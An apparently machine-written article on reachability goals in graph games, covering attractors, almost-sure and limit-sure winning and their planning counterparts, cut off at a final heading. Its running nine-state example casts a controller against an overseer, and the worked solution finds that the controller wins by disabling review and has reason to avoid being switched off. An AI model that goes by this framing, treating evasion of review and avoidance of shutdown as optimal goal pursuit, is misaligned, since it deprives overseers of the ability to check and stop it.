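# Winning regions of reachability goals under adversarial, stochastic and cooperative environment models

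## Reachability goals, game graphs and winning regions

A reachability goal requires a system to eventually reach one of a given set of states, by any route and with no deadline. A robot that must deliver a parcel has such a goal, as does a program that must finish a job and return the result. If the system made every move itself, deciding whether it can succeed would only require searching for a path to one of those states. Usually, however, the outcome also depends on events the system does not control, as when an object slips from the gripper, another machine takes the only free lane, or a person declines to sign. Computer scientists model this as a game on a graph between a *controller*, whose behaviour an engineer can design, and an *environment*, which makes the moves the controller does not choose. The goal's *winning region* is the set of states from which the controller can succeed.

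The subject grew out of the synthesis problem, which is how to construct a correct program directly from a statement of what it must achieve. Chatterjee and Henzinger, in *A Survey of Stochastic ω-Regular Games*, credit Alonzo Church and Richard Büchi with independently posing it. Michael Rabin solved it with logics on trees, and Büchi and Lawrence Landweber with games. Reachability goals are about the simplest that such a game can have, and much of the theory builds on them. In *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a textbook on graph games, Fijalkow (2026) calls the linear-time algorithm for solving them the book's most fundamental result.

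Whether a controller "can succeed" depends on whether the environment is assumed to be hostile, random or helpful, so each assumption gives its own winning region on the same graph. For example, a controller that can recover from any run of bad luck in a random environment may still be unable to reach its goal in a hostile one.

### States, moves and plays

A game graph is a finite set of states with arrows between them. A state describes everything the model includes about the situation at one moment, and an arrow from one state to another is a move. Every state has an owner. In *Games on Graphs* (Bertrand, Bouyer-Decitre and colleagues, 2023), a token sits on one state at a time, and the owner of that state picks an outgoing arrow and pushes the token along it. The token's path is a *play*.

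At *chance states*, which belong to neither player, a fixed probability distribution determines the next move. In the notation of Chatterjee and Henzinger, the set of states S splits into S₁ (the controller's), S₂ (the environment's) and Sₚ (chance), and E(s) is the set of states reachable from s in one move. The model is an ordinary two-player game if there are no chance states. Removing the environment states instead leaves only the controller and chance, which makes the model a *Markov decision process* (MDP). Researchers count chance as half a player, so they call an MDP a "1½-player game" and the full model a "2½-player game".

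By convention, every state has at least one outgoing move, so a play can always continue. A state where the modelled process ends is called *final*, and its only move leads back to itself. The players take turns, and both see everything that has happened so far.

The players have many names, including Player 0 and Player 1, Pathfinder and Verifier, and Eve and Adam. The initials of Eve and Adam stand for ∃ ("there is") and ∀ ("for all"), the quantifiers that every definition of winning depends on.

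### A nine-state example

One invented example, small enough to solve by hand, is used throughout. A controller's goal is to complete a task, which puts it in state g. An overseer, acting as the environment, reviews its work. In state d, the controller is switched off.

| State | Who moves | Moves | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | controller | to 2 or to 5 | submit for review, or disable review |
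| 2 | overseer | to g or to 1 | approve, or hold |
| 3 | controller | to 4 | submit for review |
| 4 | overseer | to g or to 3 | approve, or hold |
| 5 | controller | to g | review is disabled; complete the task |
| 6 | overseer | to g or to d | approve, or stop |
| 7 | controller | to 5 or to 6 | disable review, or submit for review |
| g | nobody | final | the goal |
| d | nobody | final | switched off |

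A hold sends the controller back to the state from which it submitted. From state 1, the play might be 1, 2, 1, 2, g, in which the overseer holds once and then approves. The overseer could also hold every time, so that the play alternates between 1 and 2 forever and the controller never reaches g, even though it is never switched off. From state 7, the play 7, 6, d ends with the controller switched off. The example has no starting state because a winning region classifies all nine states as winning or not.

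The table lists only the actions available to the overseer, so we need an environment model to describe how the overseer will choose among them.

### Strategies and the goal

A *strategy* is a rule that picks the next move from the history so far. Formally, a controller strategy σ maps every finite sequence of states that ends in a controller state to one of the moves available there, or to a probability distribution over those moves. An environment strategy π does the same for the environment's states. "Submit twice, then disable review after the second hold" is a strategy for state 1 that requires counting holds. "Always submit" is *memoryless*, meaning that it depends only on the current state.

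In the example, the controller has a choice only at states 1 and 7, so it has 2 × 2 = 4 memoryless strategies without lotteries. The overseer has two moves at each of three states, so it has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. Infinitely many strategies use the history, but Chatterjee and Henzinger report that for reachability goals, memoryless strategies without lotteries suffice in every turn-based model described here, with or without chance states.

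The goal itself is a set of plays. For a set T of target states,

Reach(T) = { s₀, s₁, s₂, … : sₖ is in T for some k ≥ 0 }.

In the example, T contains only g. A play that starts at g has already succeeded, because k may be 0. An opponent who wants the controller to fail must keep the play outside T forever.

### What it means to win

Fix a starting state s, a controller strategy σ and an environment strategy π. Without chance states or lotteries, exactly one play results. With them, the result is a random walk, and one can ask about its possible plays or about its probabilities. The senses of winning differ in which of these they look at, and in who has to cope with whom:

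- *Sure winning*: there is a σ such that, for all π, every possible play from s reaches T.
- *Almost-sure winning*: there is a σ such that, for all π, the play reaches T with probability 1.
- *Positive winning*: there is a σ such that, for all π, the play reaches T with probability above 0.
- *Cooperative winning*: there are a σ and a π for which some possible play reaches T.

The order of the quantifiers matters in principle. A sure-winning controller must commit to one strategy that works against every opponent, while choosing a reply after seeing the opponent's strategy can be easier, as in rock-paper-scissors. In turn-based games without chance, seeing the opponent's strategy first gives no advantage. A theorem of Donald Martin implies that, from every state of such a game, either the controller has a strategy that surely reaches the goal or the environment has one that surely prevents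 it. This can fail in games with chance. If a single coin toss leads to the goal on heads and to a dead end on tails, neither the controller nor the environment can guarantee the outcome it wants.

Coins also show how sure winning differs from almost-sure winning. Suppose a controller may toss a fair coin as often as it likes and reaches the goal at the first head. The chance of n tails in a row is (1/2)ⁿ, which tends to 0 as n grows, so the controller reaches the goal with probability 1. It therefore wins almost surely, but it does not win surely, because an endless run of tails is a possible play that never reaches the goal. Chatterjee and Henzinger observe that, for sure winning, one can give every chance state to the opponent, because only the possible outcomes matter, not their probabilities. If a model has no chance states, sure and almost-sure winning coincide.

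An MDP has no opponent to quantify over, so the phrase "for all π" drops out. A state is then positively winning exactly when it would be cooperatively winning if the environment chose the random moves to help. A helpful route to the goal is a finite path, and if it passes through n chance moves of probability at least p each, the controller completes it with probability at least pⁿ, which is above 0. This bound can be very small, such as one in ten billion for ten moves of probability one in ten.

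The overseer in the example can be hostile, random or helpful. A hostile overseer uses every move at states 2, 4 and 6 to keep the controller from g. A random one makes these chance states, tossing a coin each time the play reaches one of them. A helpful one shares the controller's goal. Before reading further, readers may want to mark on the table the states from which the controller wins surely against the hostile overseer, almost surely against the random one and cooperatively with the helpful one, and to double-check states 3 and 6.

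### The same ideas under other names

Researchers in automated planning make the same distinctions under different names. In *fully observable non-deterministic* (FOND) planning, an agent picks an action and the environment picks which of the action's possible effects occurs. Aminof, Nguyen and Rubin (2026), in *FONDANT*, call a policy (the planning term for a strategy) *strong* from a state if it reaches the goal whatever the environment does, and *weak* if it reaches the goal for some behaviour of the environment. They note that a strong policy is what the synthesis literature calls a winning strategy.

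Between the two lies the *strong-cyclic* plan. According to Pistore and Vardi (2011), in *The Planning Spectrum*, a plan is strong cyclic if one can always extend a partial execution of it to an execution that reaches the goal. Their example is a robot that tries to pick up an object until it succeeds. The robot might fail for ever, but only if the grip fails every single time, and designers usually accept that risk. Bonet and Geffner (2019), in *Qualitative Numerical Planning*, reach the same notion through *fairness*. They discard every infinite run in which a state keeps recurring while one of the possible outcomes there occurs only finitely often, and they require all the remaining runs to reach the goal. They also relate strong-cyclic policies to policies that reach the goal of an MDP with probability 1, which is how planning and game theory line up:

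| Environment | Game theory | Planning | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| hostile | sure winning | strong plan | every play reaches the goal |
| random | almost-sure winning | strong-cyclic plan | the play reaches the goal with probability 1 |
| helpful | cooperative winning | weak plan | some play reaches the goal |

Pistore and Vardi explain why planning has just three names here. In their account, a hostile player and a friendly player take turns choosing the outcomes of actions. If the hostile player makes every choice, the plan must be strong, whereas a weak plan is enough if the friendly player makes them all. If the hostile player chooses for a finite time and the friendly player chooses from then on, the plan must be strong-cyclic. The players could alternate in infinitely many other patterns, but these reduce to eight distinct requirements for general goals about the course of a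 play, and to the three in the table for reachability goals.

The middle row holds for a finite graph in which chance makes all the environment's moves with fixed, nonzero probabilities. If an opponent also moves, an almost-sure winning strategy must succeed whatever the opponent does, and the strong-cyclic definition does not account for an opponent.

Definitions of a strong plan also vary in wording. *Non-Deterministic Planning for Hyperproperty Verification* (2024) requires a number N such that every execution of at least N steps has reached the goal. On a finite graph this requirement excludes no plans, because a strategy that reaches the goal on every play must do so within some fixed number of steps (a consequence of König's lemma on infinite trees). In the running example of *Temporally Extended Goal Recognition in Fully Observable Non-Deterministic Domain Models* (Pereira, Fuggitti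 and colleagues, 2023), a car drives to its destination through one intermediate stop, and a tyre may go flat on the way there. The plan routes the car through a stop that has a spare, so the trip takes two actions if no tyre goes flat and three if one does. There is no such bound for the robot that keeps trying to pick up its object.

### Why a bare goal constrains the controller

The goal "reach g" prohibits nothing. In *Safety, Liveness, and Fairness*, Lamport (2019) classes such requirements as *liveness* properties, meaning that any finite sequence of states can be extended to one that satisfies them. For example, if x must equal 3 at some point and has not yet done so, one can always append a state in which it does. When a system violates a *safety* property, by contrast, an observer can identify the step that violated it.

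The arrows of a game graph form a safety property, since every step must follow an arrow. When this property is combined with the goal, a path can no longer be extended with arbitrary states, so it may reach a point from which the goal is unreachable. In an example from Lamport, a variable x starts at 1, and every change multiplies it by a whole number from 2 to 7. The liveness requirement is that x be odd infinitely often. The rules permit multiplication by 6, but x would then stay even under any further multiplication, and the requirement could never be met. Meeting it therefore requires never multiplying by 2, 4 or 6, a restriction that appears in neither the rules nor the requirement.

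Computer scientists call a specification *machine closed* if every finite behaviour that obeys the rules can still go on to meet the liveness requirement. Frank Dederichs and Rainer Weber regarded it as an anomaly when a liveness requirement rules out steps that the rules allow, and argued that specifications should avoid this. Abadi, Alpern and colleagues (1991), in *Preserving Liveness*, replied that most reasonable specifications would be machine closed, but that insisting on it was "neither desirable nor possible", partly because specifications that are not machine closed arise in proofs that one specification implements another. Lamport, one of the seven signatories, still advises engineers to write machine-closed system specifications, since otherwise the rule for the next step is not enough to tell whether a step is allowed. The advice is sound, but a controller with a goal and a map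 full of dead ends is in the position it warns about. In the example, no move leads out of state d, so a controller whose goal is to reach g has a reason to avoid d even though no rule forbids entering it.

Machine closure requires only that *some* continuation reach the goal, which is the cooperative condition. A hostile environment makes more states off limits, because the opponent can block routes to the goal. Bertrand and colleagues prove that, in games without chance, a play that follows a winning strategy never leaves the winning region. Their proof assumes that a winning play remains winning when its beginning is removed. Reachability goals can lack this property, since the removed part may contain the only visit to the goal. The property holds here because g is final, so a play that reaches it stays there.

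The same restriction applies to almost-sure winning. If the controller enters, with positive probability, a state from which it can no longer reach g with probability 1, its overall chance of success is below 1. In either sense of winning, the controller must therefore avoid every move that can lead out of its winning region. It must also eventually make certain moves, because otherwise it could cycle inside the region forever without reaching g. Both sets of moves depend on the region's boundary, which depends on what the modeller assumes about the overseer.

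## Computing the region against an adversarial environment

The controller wins against an adversarial environment only from states where it can guarantee reaching the goal g. An algorithm finds these states by working backwards from g, and the resulting set is called the *attractor* of g.

### Building the attractor

For a graph without chance states, the algorithm runs as follows:

1. Start with the target states.
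2. Add each controller state that has at least one move into the set, and each environment state whose moves all lead into the set.
3. Repeat step 2 until it adds nothing.

One good move is enough at a controller state, because the controller will take it. At an environment state every move has to be good, because a hostile environment will take any move that stays outside the set. In symbols, with A₀ = T,

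Aₖ₊₁ = Aₖ ∪ { s in S₁ : some state of E(s) is in Aₖ } ∪ { s in S₂ : every state of E(s) is in Aₖ }.

Every round except the last adds at least one state, so the algorithm takes no more rounds than the graph has states.

In the example, the set starts as {g}. State 5 joins in the first round because the controller can move from it to g. State 2 also has a move to g, but the overseer chooses the move there and could go to 1, which is still outside the set. In the second round, states 1 and 7 join because the controller can move from either to 5. Both of the overseer's moves at 2 now lead into the set, so 2 joins in the third round.

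The fourth round adds no states. States 3 and 4 could each join only if the other were already in the set. State 6 cannot join because it has a move to d, which has no way out.

| State | Joins in round | Why |
|---|---|---|
| g | 0 | it is the target |
| 5 | 1 | the controller can move to g |
| 1 | 2 | the controller can move to 5 |
| 7 | 2 | the controller can move to 5 |
| 2 | 3 | both of the overseer's moves, to g and to 1, lead into the set |
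| 3, 4, 6, d | never | the overseer can keep the play away from g |

The winning region against a hostile overseer is therefore {g, 1, 2, 5, 7}, five of the nine states. State 3 is outside it because the overseer can hold every submission, even though a controller that starts there is never switched off.

### Ranks and the two winning strategies

A state's *rank* is the round in which it joins the attractor. States outside the attractor have infinite rank. Always moving to a state of lower rank is a memoryless winning strategy for the controller. At states 1 and 7, the controller moves to state 5, which has rank 1. In both cases it wins by disabling review.

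This works because the rank falls at every step until the play reaches a target. If a non-target state of rank k belongs to the controller, at least one of its moves leads to a state of lower rank, and the strategy picks such a move. If it belongs to the environment, all its moves lead to states of lower rank. Since the rank is a whole number and cannot fall below 0, the play reaches a target within k steps. *Linear Time Algorithm for Weak Parity Games* (2008) states a looser bound, that the play needs at most as many steps as the attractor has states.

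The rank is also the longest delay the opponent can force. From state 2, which has rank 3, the overseer can hold once and make the play run 2, 1, 5, g, but it cannot delay a controller that follows the ranks any longer.

Other strategies can also win. For example, a controller at state 1 can submit its work ten times and then disable review. It still reaches g on every play, although each submission moves it from rank 2 to rank 3.

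The environment can win from every state outside the attractor. The algorithm adds a controller state if at least one of its moves leads into the attractor, and an environment state if all of its moves do. Outside the attractor, therefore, every controller move stays outside, and each environment state has at least one move that stays outside. By always choosing such a move, the environment keeps the play away from the targets forever, since they all lie in the attractor. In the example, it holds at state 4 and stops at state 6. Bertrand and colleagues call such a set of states a *trap* for the controller. Since every state lies in either the attractor or the trap, this argument also directly proves, for reachability goals, Martin's result that one player or the other can always win.

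### How long the computation takes

Bertrand and colleagues use counters to avoid checking every arrow again in every round, which could make the running time grow with the number of states multiplied by the number of arrows. When a state joins the attractor, their algorithm follows its incoming arrows backwards. If an arrow comes from a controller state, that state joins in the next round. If it comes from an environment state, the algorithm adds one to that state's counter, and the state joins once the counter equals its number of outgoing moves. In the example, the counter of state 2 rises to 1 when g joins and to 2 when state 1 joins. The counters of states 4 and 6 stop at 1.

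The algorithm handles each arrow at most once, so for a graph with m arrows it takes time O(m), which is at most proportional to m. It also yields all the ranks, and with them the winning strategy. *Conditionally Optimal Algorithms for Generalized Büchi Games* (2016) gives a slightly sharper bound, which counts only the arrows that lead into the attractor, and credits it to Beeri (1980) and Immerman (1981). The example has 14 arrows, including the loops at g and d, and 9 of them lead into the attractor.

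Linear time is the best one could hope for, but the graph may be enormous. Svozil (2021), in *Leveraging the Power of Graph Algorithms*, gives the example of a program with an array of 20 bits and two variables that each hold a digit from 0 to 9. Its graph has at least 2²⁰ × 10² states, more than 100 million, and each further bit doubles the number. *Symbolic* algorithms handle such graphs by operating on compact descriptions of sets of states. Computing the attractor suits this approach because each round only requires finding the states that have a move into a given set and applying some basic set operations.

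### When both players move at once

The overseer in the example sees a submission before ruling on it, but in many systems neither side sees the other's move before choosing its own. *Concurrent Reachability Games* (de Alfaro, Henzinger and Kupferman, 2007) studies games in which both players choose at the same moment and their choices together determine the next state. The opponent is as hostile as before and knows the whole history, but not the controller's current choice. In the 1998 conference version, de Alfaro and colleagues called the turn-based model naive because real systems and their environments usually choose independently. That seems too harsh for a review process, which is turn-based by design, but it is fair for two robots approaching the same doorway.

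Their first game is Left-or-Right. The controller throws a snowball at either the left or the right window of a house, and at the same moment the opponent chooses which window to stand behind. If the snowball hits the opponent, the controller has reached its goal. If not, they play another round.

No fixed plan guarantees a hit. A fixed plan, whether "always left" or something more elaborate, determines each throw from the history, so some opponent strategy stands behind the other window every time. A winning controller strategy has to work against every opponent strategy, including one that a real opponent would be unlikely to find. De Alfaro and colleagues compare the situation to spying, because against a fixed plan the opponent can do as well as if it saw each throw before choosing a window.

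Suppose the controller now tosses a fair coin before each throw. Each throw then hits the opponent with probability 1/2, whichever window the opponent chooses and however well it knows the controller's method. The controller wins almost surely but not surely, as in the earlier example of repeated coin tosses, even though this game has no chance states. It needs two throws on average. The controller could also draw a complete plan at random beforehand, provided the opponent did not learn which one.

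The coin helps the controller only because the opponent cannot see the throw before choosing a window. If the players took turns and the opponent chose after seeing the throw, it would never be hit, with or without a coin. If the opponent had to choose first, in full view, the controller would hit it with the first throw. The opponent has the same goal in all three versions, but the starting state is not winning in any sense when the opponent moves second, surely winning when it moves first, and almost-surely winning when both move at once. A model of a hostile environment therefore has to specify what the environment observes as well as its goal.

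De Alfaro and colleagues prove that in turn-based games without chance, the controller can either reach the goal surely or be held to probability 0. So from states 3, 4 and 6 of the example, a hostile overseer can reduce the controller's chance of success to zero, however the controller randomizes its moves. When the players move simultaneously, the highest probability the controller can guarantee may lie between 0 and 1. If Left-or-Right lasted only one round, for example, it would be 1/2.

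### Winning with probability as close to 1 as desired

The second game, Hide-or-Run, adds a risk that the controller cannot undo. The controller is hiding behind a small hill and wants to get home. The opponent has a single snowball. In each round the controller hides or runs while the opponent waits or throws:

| | Opponent waits | Opponent throws |
|---|---|---|
| Controller hides | they play another round | the snowball is gone, and the controller is safe |
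| Controller runs | the controller gets home | the controller is hit and loses |

Suppose the controller runs with a small probability p in each round. If the opponent never throws, the controller will eventually run and get home. If the opponent throws in some round, the controller is running then with probability at most p, so it gets home with probability at least 1 − p. Choosing a small enough p therefore makes the controller's chance of success arbitrarily close to 1.

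However, the controller cannot guarantee reaching the goal with probability 1. If it never runs, it stays behind the hill forever when the opponent keeps waiting. Otherwise, there is a first round in which it runs with positive probability, and an opponent that saves its snowball for that round hits the controller with that probability.

This is *limit-sure winning*, which means that for every ε > 0, the controller has a strategy that reaches the goal with probability greater than 1 − ε, whatever the opponent does. The strategy may depend on ε, so a single strategy need not work for every ε. As de Alfaro and colleagues point out, this matches the usual notion of winning in game theory, where the *value* of a game is the highest probability that the controller can guarantee or approach. A state is limit-sure winning exactly when its value is 1.

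A stronger guarantee of getting home means a longer wait. With p = 1/100, the controller is at least 99% likely to get home, but it spends an average of 100 rounds behind the hill if the opponent only waits. Raising the guarantee to 99.9% raises that average to 1,000 rounds.

To keep the controller's chance below 1 with a single strategy, the opponent has to keep count of the rounds. If it threw with the same positive probability in every round, the controller could hide until the throw came. If it never threw, the controller could run at once. The opponent can succeed by throwing with probability 1/4 in the first round, 1/8 in the second, 1/16 in the third and so on. These probabilities add up to 1/2, so there is at least an even chance that the snowball never comes, which defeats a controller that hides forever. A controller that runs is also at risk, because a throw is possible in every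 round. De Alfaro and colleagues show that no strategy with finite memory can do this.

### Computing the three regions

The attractor algorithm needs only a small change to compute the sure-winning region when both players move at the same time. It adds a state if the controller has a move there that leads into the set whatever the opponent chooses. This condition would be the same if the opponent saw the controller's move before choosing, so hiding that move does not enlarge the sure-winning region. In Left-or-Right, the algorithm adds no states to the goal set.

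De Alfaro and colleagues compute the almost-sure region by starting with all the states and repeatedly removing some. Each pass removes the non-goal states in which the opponent can confine the play, along with every state from which the controller cannot be certain of avoiding them. It then deletes any controller move that might lead out of the remaining set. With fewer moves, the controller may be easier to confine, so the algorithm repeats these steps until nothing changes.

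In Hide-or-Run, the first pass removes the state in which the controller has been hit. Running might lead there, so the algorithm deletes that move. The controller can then only hide, and the opponent can keep it behind the hill by waiting. The second pass therefore removes the hill as well, leaving only the safe state and home.

The algorithm for limit-sure winning allows a risky move if the controller can make the odds of escape over capture as high as it wants. Behind the hill, a controller that runs with probability ε has odds of at least (1 − ε) to ε in any round that changes the state. These odds are 99 to 1 when ε = 1/100, and they grow without limit as ε approaches 0, so the algorithm keeps the hill in the limit-sure region.

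de Alfaro and colleagues summarise the three kinds of winning as follows. The times to the goal are measured in rounds, and the entries describe what holds in general.

| | Sure | Almost-sure | Limit-sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to compute the region | linear | quadratic | quadratic |
| Controller's winning strategy | memoryless, no lottery | memoryless, may need a lottery | memoryless, a different one for each ε |
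| Time to the goal | bounded | unbounded | unbounded |
| Expected time to the goal | bounded | bounded | unbounded |

The running times are relative to the size of the game, which here counts every combination of moves that the two players could make in each state. A surely winning controller can guarantee that it finishes in at most as many rounds as there are states. Left-or-Right has no such deadline, since any number of misses in a row is possible, but the expected number of throws is finite. In Hide-or-Run even the expected time is infinite against some opponents, because the controller may be hit and then never gets home. An engineer who needs a deadline therefore needs a surely winning controller, even when a randomized strategy could make the probability of failure arbitrarily small.

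The last two columns differ only when players move simultaneously. De Alfaro and colleagues prove that almost-sure and limit-sure winning coincide in turn-based games, even with chance states. In turn-based games without chance states, all three kinds of winning coincide, so the five states found above are also the example's almost-sure and limit-sure regions against a hostile overseer.

### Teams that cannot share a coin

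So far the controller has been a single player, but it can also be a team whose members may be unable to coordinate their random choices. *Randomise Alone, Reach as a Team* (Brice, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) studies teams whose members agree on their strategies in advance but randomise privately, so that neither their teammates nor the opponent see the results.

In one example, two robots have to move an object past a sliding door. In each round, each robot pushes left or right while a hostile environment opens one side. If both push towards the open side, the object goes through. If both push towards the closed side, they can try again. If they push in different directions, the object breaks. By using a shared secret coin to choose the direction, the robots always push the same way and match the opening half the time, so they eventually succeed with probability 1.

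Without a shared coin, their chance of success drops to at most 1/3, which they can achieve by each tossing a fair coin. In each round they then succeed with probability 1/4, break the object with probability 1/2 and try again with probability 1/4, so a round that ends the game is a success with probability 1/3. Agreeing on a fixed sequence of pushes would prevent breakage, but the environment could then open the wrong side every time.

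The order of commitment matters here too, because the robots would succeed with probability at least 1/2 if the environment had to fix its strategy first and they could respond to it. For sure winning, however, lotteries do not help and the team can be treated as one player, so the attractor algorithm still applies.

Private coins also make the region harder to compute. Brice and colleagues prove that deciding whether a team can win almost surely is NP-complete, while the same question takes polynomial time for a single controller. Memoryless strategies still suffice for the team, so a solver can encode the question as a logical formula and pass it to standard software.

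One benchmark is a pursuit game in which agents must meet while avoiding a pursuer. The new solver handled instances with more than 97,000 transitions within a ten-minute limit. Compared with PRISM-games, an established tool that assumes shared coins, it solved the shared-coin version faster on the smaller games and somewhat slower on the largest. The evidence for almost-sure winning comes only from this family of games, because the teams in the other two benchmarks had no interesting way to win with probability 1.

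Finding the highest probability that a team can guarantee was harder. Translating a whole game into a single formula timed out even on small instances. A numerical method that improves its estimates state by state solved the largest instances, and its results were close to the exact values where those were known. Its estimates are lower bounds, so the team may be able to do better than they indicate. Brice and colleagues leave open how to decide whether a team with private coins can win limit-surely.

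## Computing the region in a stochastic environment

If the overseer in the example decides at random, states 2, 4 and 6 become chance states and the model becomes a Markov decision process. The winning region is then the set of states from which some strategy reaches the goal almost surely.

The standard algorithm starts with all the states and deletes those from which the controller can fail. Building the region outwards from g, as the attractor algorithm does, gives the wrong answer in a stochastic environment. If a chance state were added only when all its moves led into the set, states 3 and 4 would both be left out, as they were against a hostile overseer, because each could be added only after the other. Yet a controller that keeps submitting from state 3 will eventually get the overseer's approval with probability 1. If one move into the set were enough, state 6 would be added, even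 though the overseer may switch the controller off there.

### The deletion algorithm

1. Delete every state that has no path to the goal through the remaining states.
2. Delete every chance state that has a move to a deleted state, and every controller state whose moves all lead to deleted states. Repeat this step until it deletes nothing more.
3. If this pass deleted any states, return to step 1. Otherwise stop.

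In the example, step 1 deletes d, the only state with no path to g. Step 2 deletes 6, which has a move to d. State 7 has a move to 6, but it is kept because the controller can go to 5 instead. On the second pass, every remaining state has a path to g, so the algorithm stops. The almost-sure region is {g, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 7}.

Other graphs need more passes. Bertrand and colleagues give an example in which the controller can either stay where it is or take a gamble that leads to the goal or to a dead end with equal probability. The first pass deletes the dead end and the gamble. The controller's state remains because staying put is still possible, but it no longer has a path to the goal, so the second pass deletes it.

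Each deletion is correct because a strategy that succeeds with probability 1 can never risk entering a losing state. A state is therefore losing if it is a chance state with a move to a losing state, if it is a controller state whose moves all lead to losing states, or if every path from it to the goal passes through a losing state.

The last step is to show that the controller wins from every remaining state. From each of these states, it can follow a shortest path to the goal. Let ℓ be the number of remaining states and p the smallest probability of any chance move among them. The controller then reaches the goal within ℓ steps with probability at least p^ℓ. If a chance move takes it off the path, it is still in the region and can try again from there. Bertrand and colleagues conclude that the probability of not reaching the goal within j × ℓ steps is at most (1 − p^ℓ)^j, which tends to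 0 as j grows.

This bound can be very loose. In the example with fair coins, ℓ = 7 and p = 1/2, so the bound after 14 steps is (1 − 1/128)², or about 0.98. A controller that starts in state 3 has had seven reviews by then, and the true probability that all of them ended in a hold is 1/128, or about 0.008.

For a graph with n states and m arrows, the algorithm takes time O(n × m), since it makes at most about n passes and each takes linear time. Bertrand and colleagues also show that the problem is as hard as evaluating a Boolean circuit. An OR gate becomes a controller state, and an AND gate becomes a chance state that moves to each of its two inputs with probability 1/2. A gate is true exactly when the controller wins almost surely from the corresponding state. The chance states behave like hostile ones here because a circuit has no cycles, so there are only finitely many plays and any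 failing play has positive probability. States 3 and 4 can belong to the random region but not the hostile one only because they form a cycle.

### Why the exact probabilities do not matter

The deletion algorithm checks which moves are possible, but not how likely they are. An overseer that approves 99% of submissions at state 4 therefore gives the same region as one that approves 1%. The approval rate affects how quickly the probability of failure falls, but not its limit.

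Changing a probability to 0, however, can change the region, because it removes an arrow from the graph. State 6 would join the region if the overseer never stopped the controller there, and states 3 and 4 would leave it if the overseer never approved at state 4.

The probabilities also have to stay fixed. Suppose the overseer grows more sceptical with every resubmission, approving with probability 1/4 at the first review, 1/9 at the second, 1/16 at the third and so on. Approval is possible at every review, but the probability that it never comes is 3/4 × 8/9 × 15/16 × … = 1/2.

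The result also fails for an overseer that follows a schedule. *The Stochastic Arrival Problem* (Webster, 2022) studies graphs in which some states use their outgoing moves in a fixed rotation, one per visit. If the rotation at state 6 began with approval, the controller would always reach g from there, because the play would never return to 6 for the next move. If it began with a stop, the controller would always fail. The possible moves are the same in both cases, so they no longer determine the region. Webster proves that when a graph mixes such states with chance states, deciding whether a play reaches its target with probability 1 is coNP-complete, even if no player makes choices. A fast general algorithm for these graphs is therefore unlikely.

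### Fairness as chance without numbers

Planning researchers often have no probabilities, so they assume fairness instead. In the example, fairness rules out the endless play 3, 4, 3, 4, …, in which state 4 keeps recurring but the overseer never approves. It does not rule out 6, d, d, …, because that play visits state 6 only once. The winning region under fairness therefore includes states 3 and 4 but not 6, as it does under the deletion algorithm.

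The two regions coincide on every finite graph. Suppose a controller in the almost-sure region always follows a shortest path to the goal, but some fair play never reaches it. Since the graph is finite, some state on that play recurs infinitely often. By fairness, the next state on its shortest path also recurs, then the one after that, and eventually the goal, which is a contradiction. Zielonka (2018), in *Simple Stochastic Games*, uses a similar argument for chance, based on the fact that a random move available infinitely often occurs infinitely often with probability 1. This fact also gives the converse, because outside the region every strategy fails with positive probability against a random environment. Random plays are fair with probability 1, so some failing play is fair.

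This is why strong-cyclic plans correspond to almost-sure winning. Bonet and Geffner add that a strong plan is a strong-cyclic plan that never visits the same state twice.

Fairness can be a false assumption even when every outcome is possible. Bonet and Geffner study plans that must work for any number of objects, such as a plan for clearing all the blocks stacked on top of a given block. Their model records whether any blocks are left, but not how many. In this model, removing a block may or may not clear the pile, so ordinary fairness would imply that a robot that keeps removing one block and putting it back eventually clears the pile. With ten blocks, that robot would never finish. Bonet and Geffner therefore assume only that a quantity reaches zero if actions keep decreasing it and eventually stop increasing it.

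### The highest probability of reaching the goal

The almost-sure region leaves out state 6 whether the overseer stops the controller there nine times in ten or once in a million. To tell these cases apart, let x(s) be the highest probability of reaching g that any controller strategy achieves from state s. If δ(s, t) is the probability that chance moves from s to t, these numbers satisfy

- x(g) = 1,
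- x(s) = the maximum of x(t) over all t in E(s), if s is a controller state,
- x(s) = the sum of δ(s, t) × x(t) over all t in E(s), if s is a chance state.

Suppose the overseer stops the controller at state 6 with probability 0.1 and otherwise approves. Then x(6) = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × x(d). The only move at d leads back to d, so its equation is x(d) = x(d), which any number satisfies. Bertrand and colleagues prove that the correct values are the smallest ones that satisfy all the equations. Here x(d) = 0, x(6) = 0.9, and the other seven states have value 1. Setting x(d) = 1 would instead give x(6) = 1, which would treat being switched off as a success.

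One way to find the values is to start with 1 at g and 0 everywhere else, then repeatedly recompute each state's value from those of its successors. After k rounds, each state's value is the highest probability of reaching g from it within k moves. If the overseer approves half the time at state 4, the value of state 3 is 0.5 after two rounds, 0.75 after four and 0.875 after six, and it keeps approaching 1 without ever reaching it.

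Linear programming gives the exact values in polynomial time. The program sets x to 1 at g and to 0 at every state with no path to g. It requires the value of each remaining controller state to be at least that of every successor, and the value of each remaining chance state to be at least the weighted average of its successors' values. Under these constraints, it minimizes the sum of all the values.

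Knowing the values is not always enough to find a good strategy. In another example from Bertrand and colleagues, the controller can move to the goal or to a side state that leads straight back. Every state has value 1, so a controller that picks any successor with the highest value might go back and forth forever. To avoid this, the controller can discard every move that lowers its highest achievable probability of reaching the goal, then follow a shortest path to the goal using the remaining moves. The resulting strategy is memoryless and optimal.

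### Regions defined by a threshold

An engineer who can tolerate some risk can choose a threshold θ and accept every state with x(s) ≥ θ. If the overseer stops the controller at state 6 with probability 0.1, the regions are as follows.

| Threshold | Region | Number of states |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | g, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | 8 |
| 0.95 | g, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 7 | 7 |
| 1 | g, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 7 | 7 |

At threshold 1, the result is the almost-sure region. At thresholds below 1, the region can depend on the exact probabilities. For example, state 6 would also meet the 0.95 threshold if the probability of a stop were 0.05 instead of 0.1.

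A controller can always stay inside the almost-sure region, but it may be unable to stay inside a region with a threshold below 1. At threshold 0.9, for example, state 6 is in the region, but a play goes from there to d, which is outside, with probability 0.1.

Webster shows that a program that can test whether a value is at least 1/2 can also test any other threshold. To test state 6 against 0.95, one adds a new starting state that moves to 6 with probability 1/1.9, or about 0.53, and otherwise to a dead end. The new state has value 0.9/1.9, or about 0.47, which is below 1/2, so state 6 fails the test. For thresholds below 1/2, the new state moves either to the state being tested or straight to the goal. The same method works for models that also contain an opponent.

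### How long the controller may have to wait

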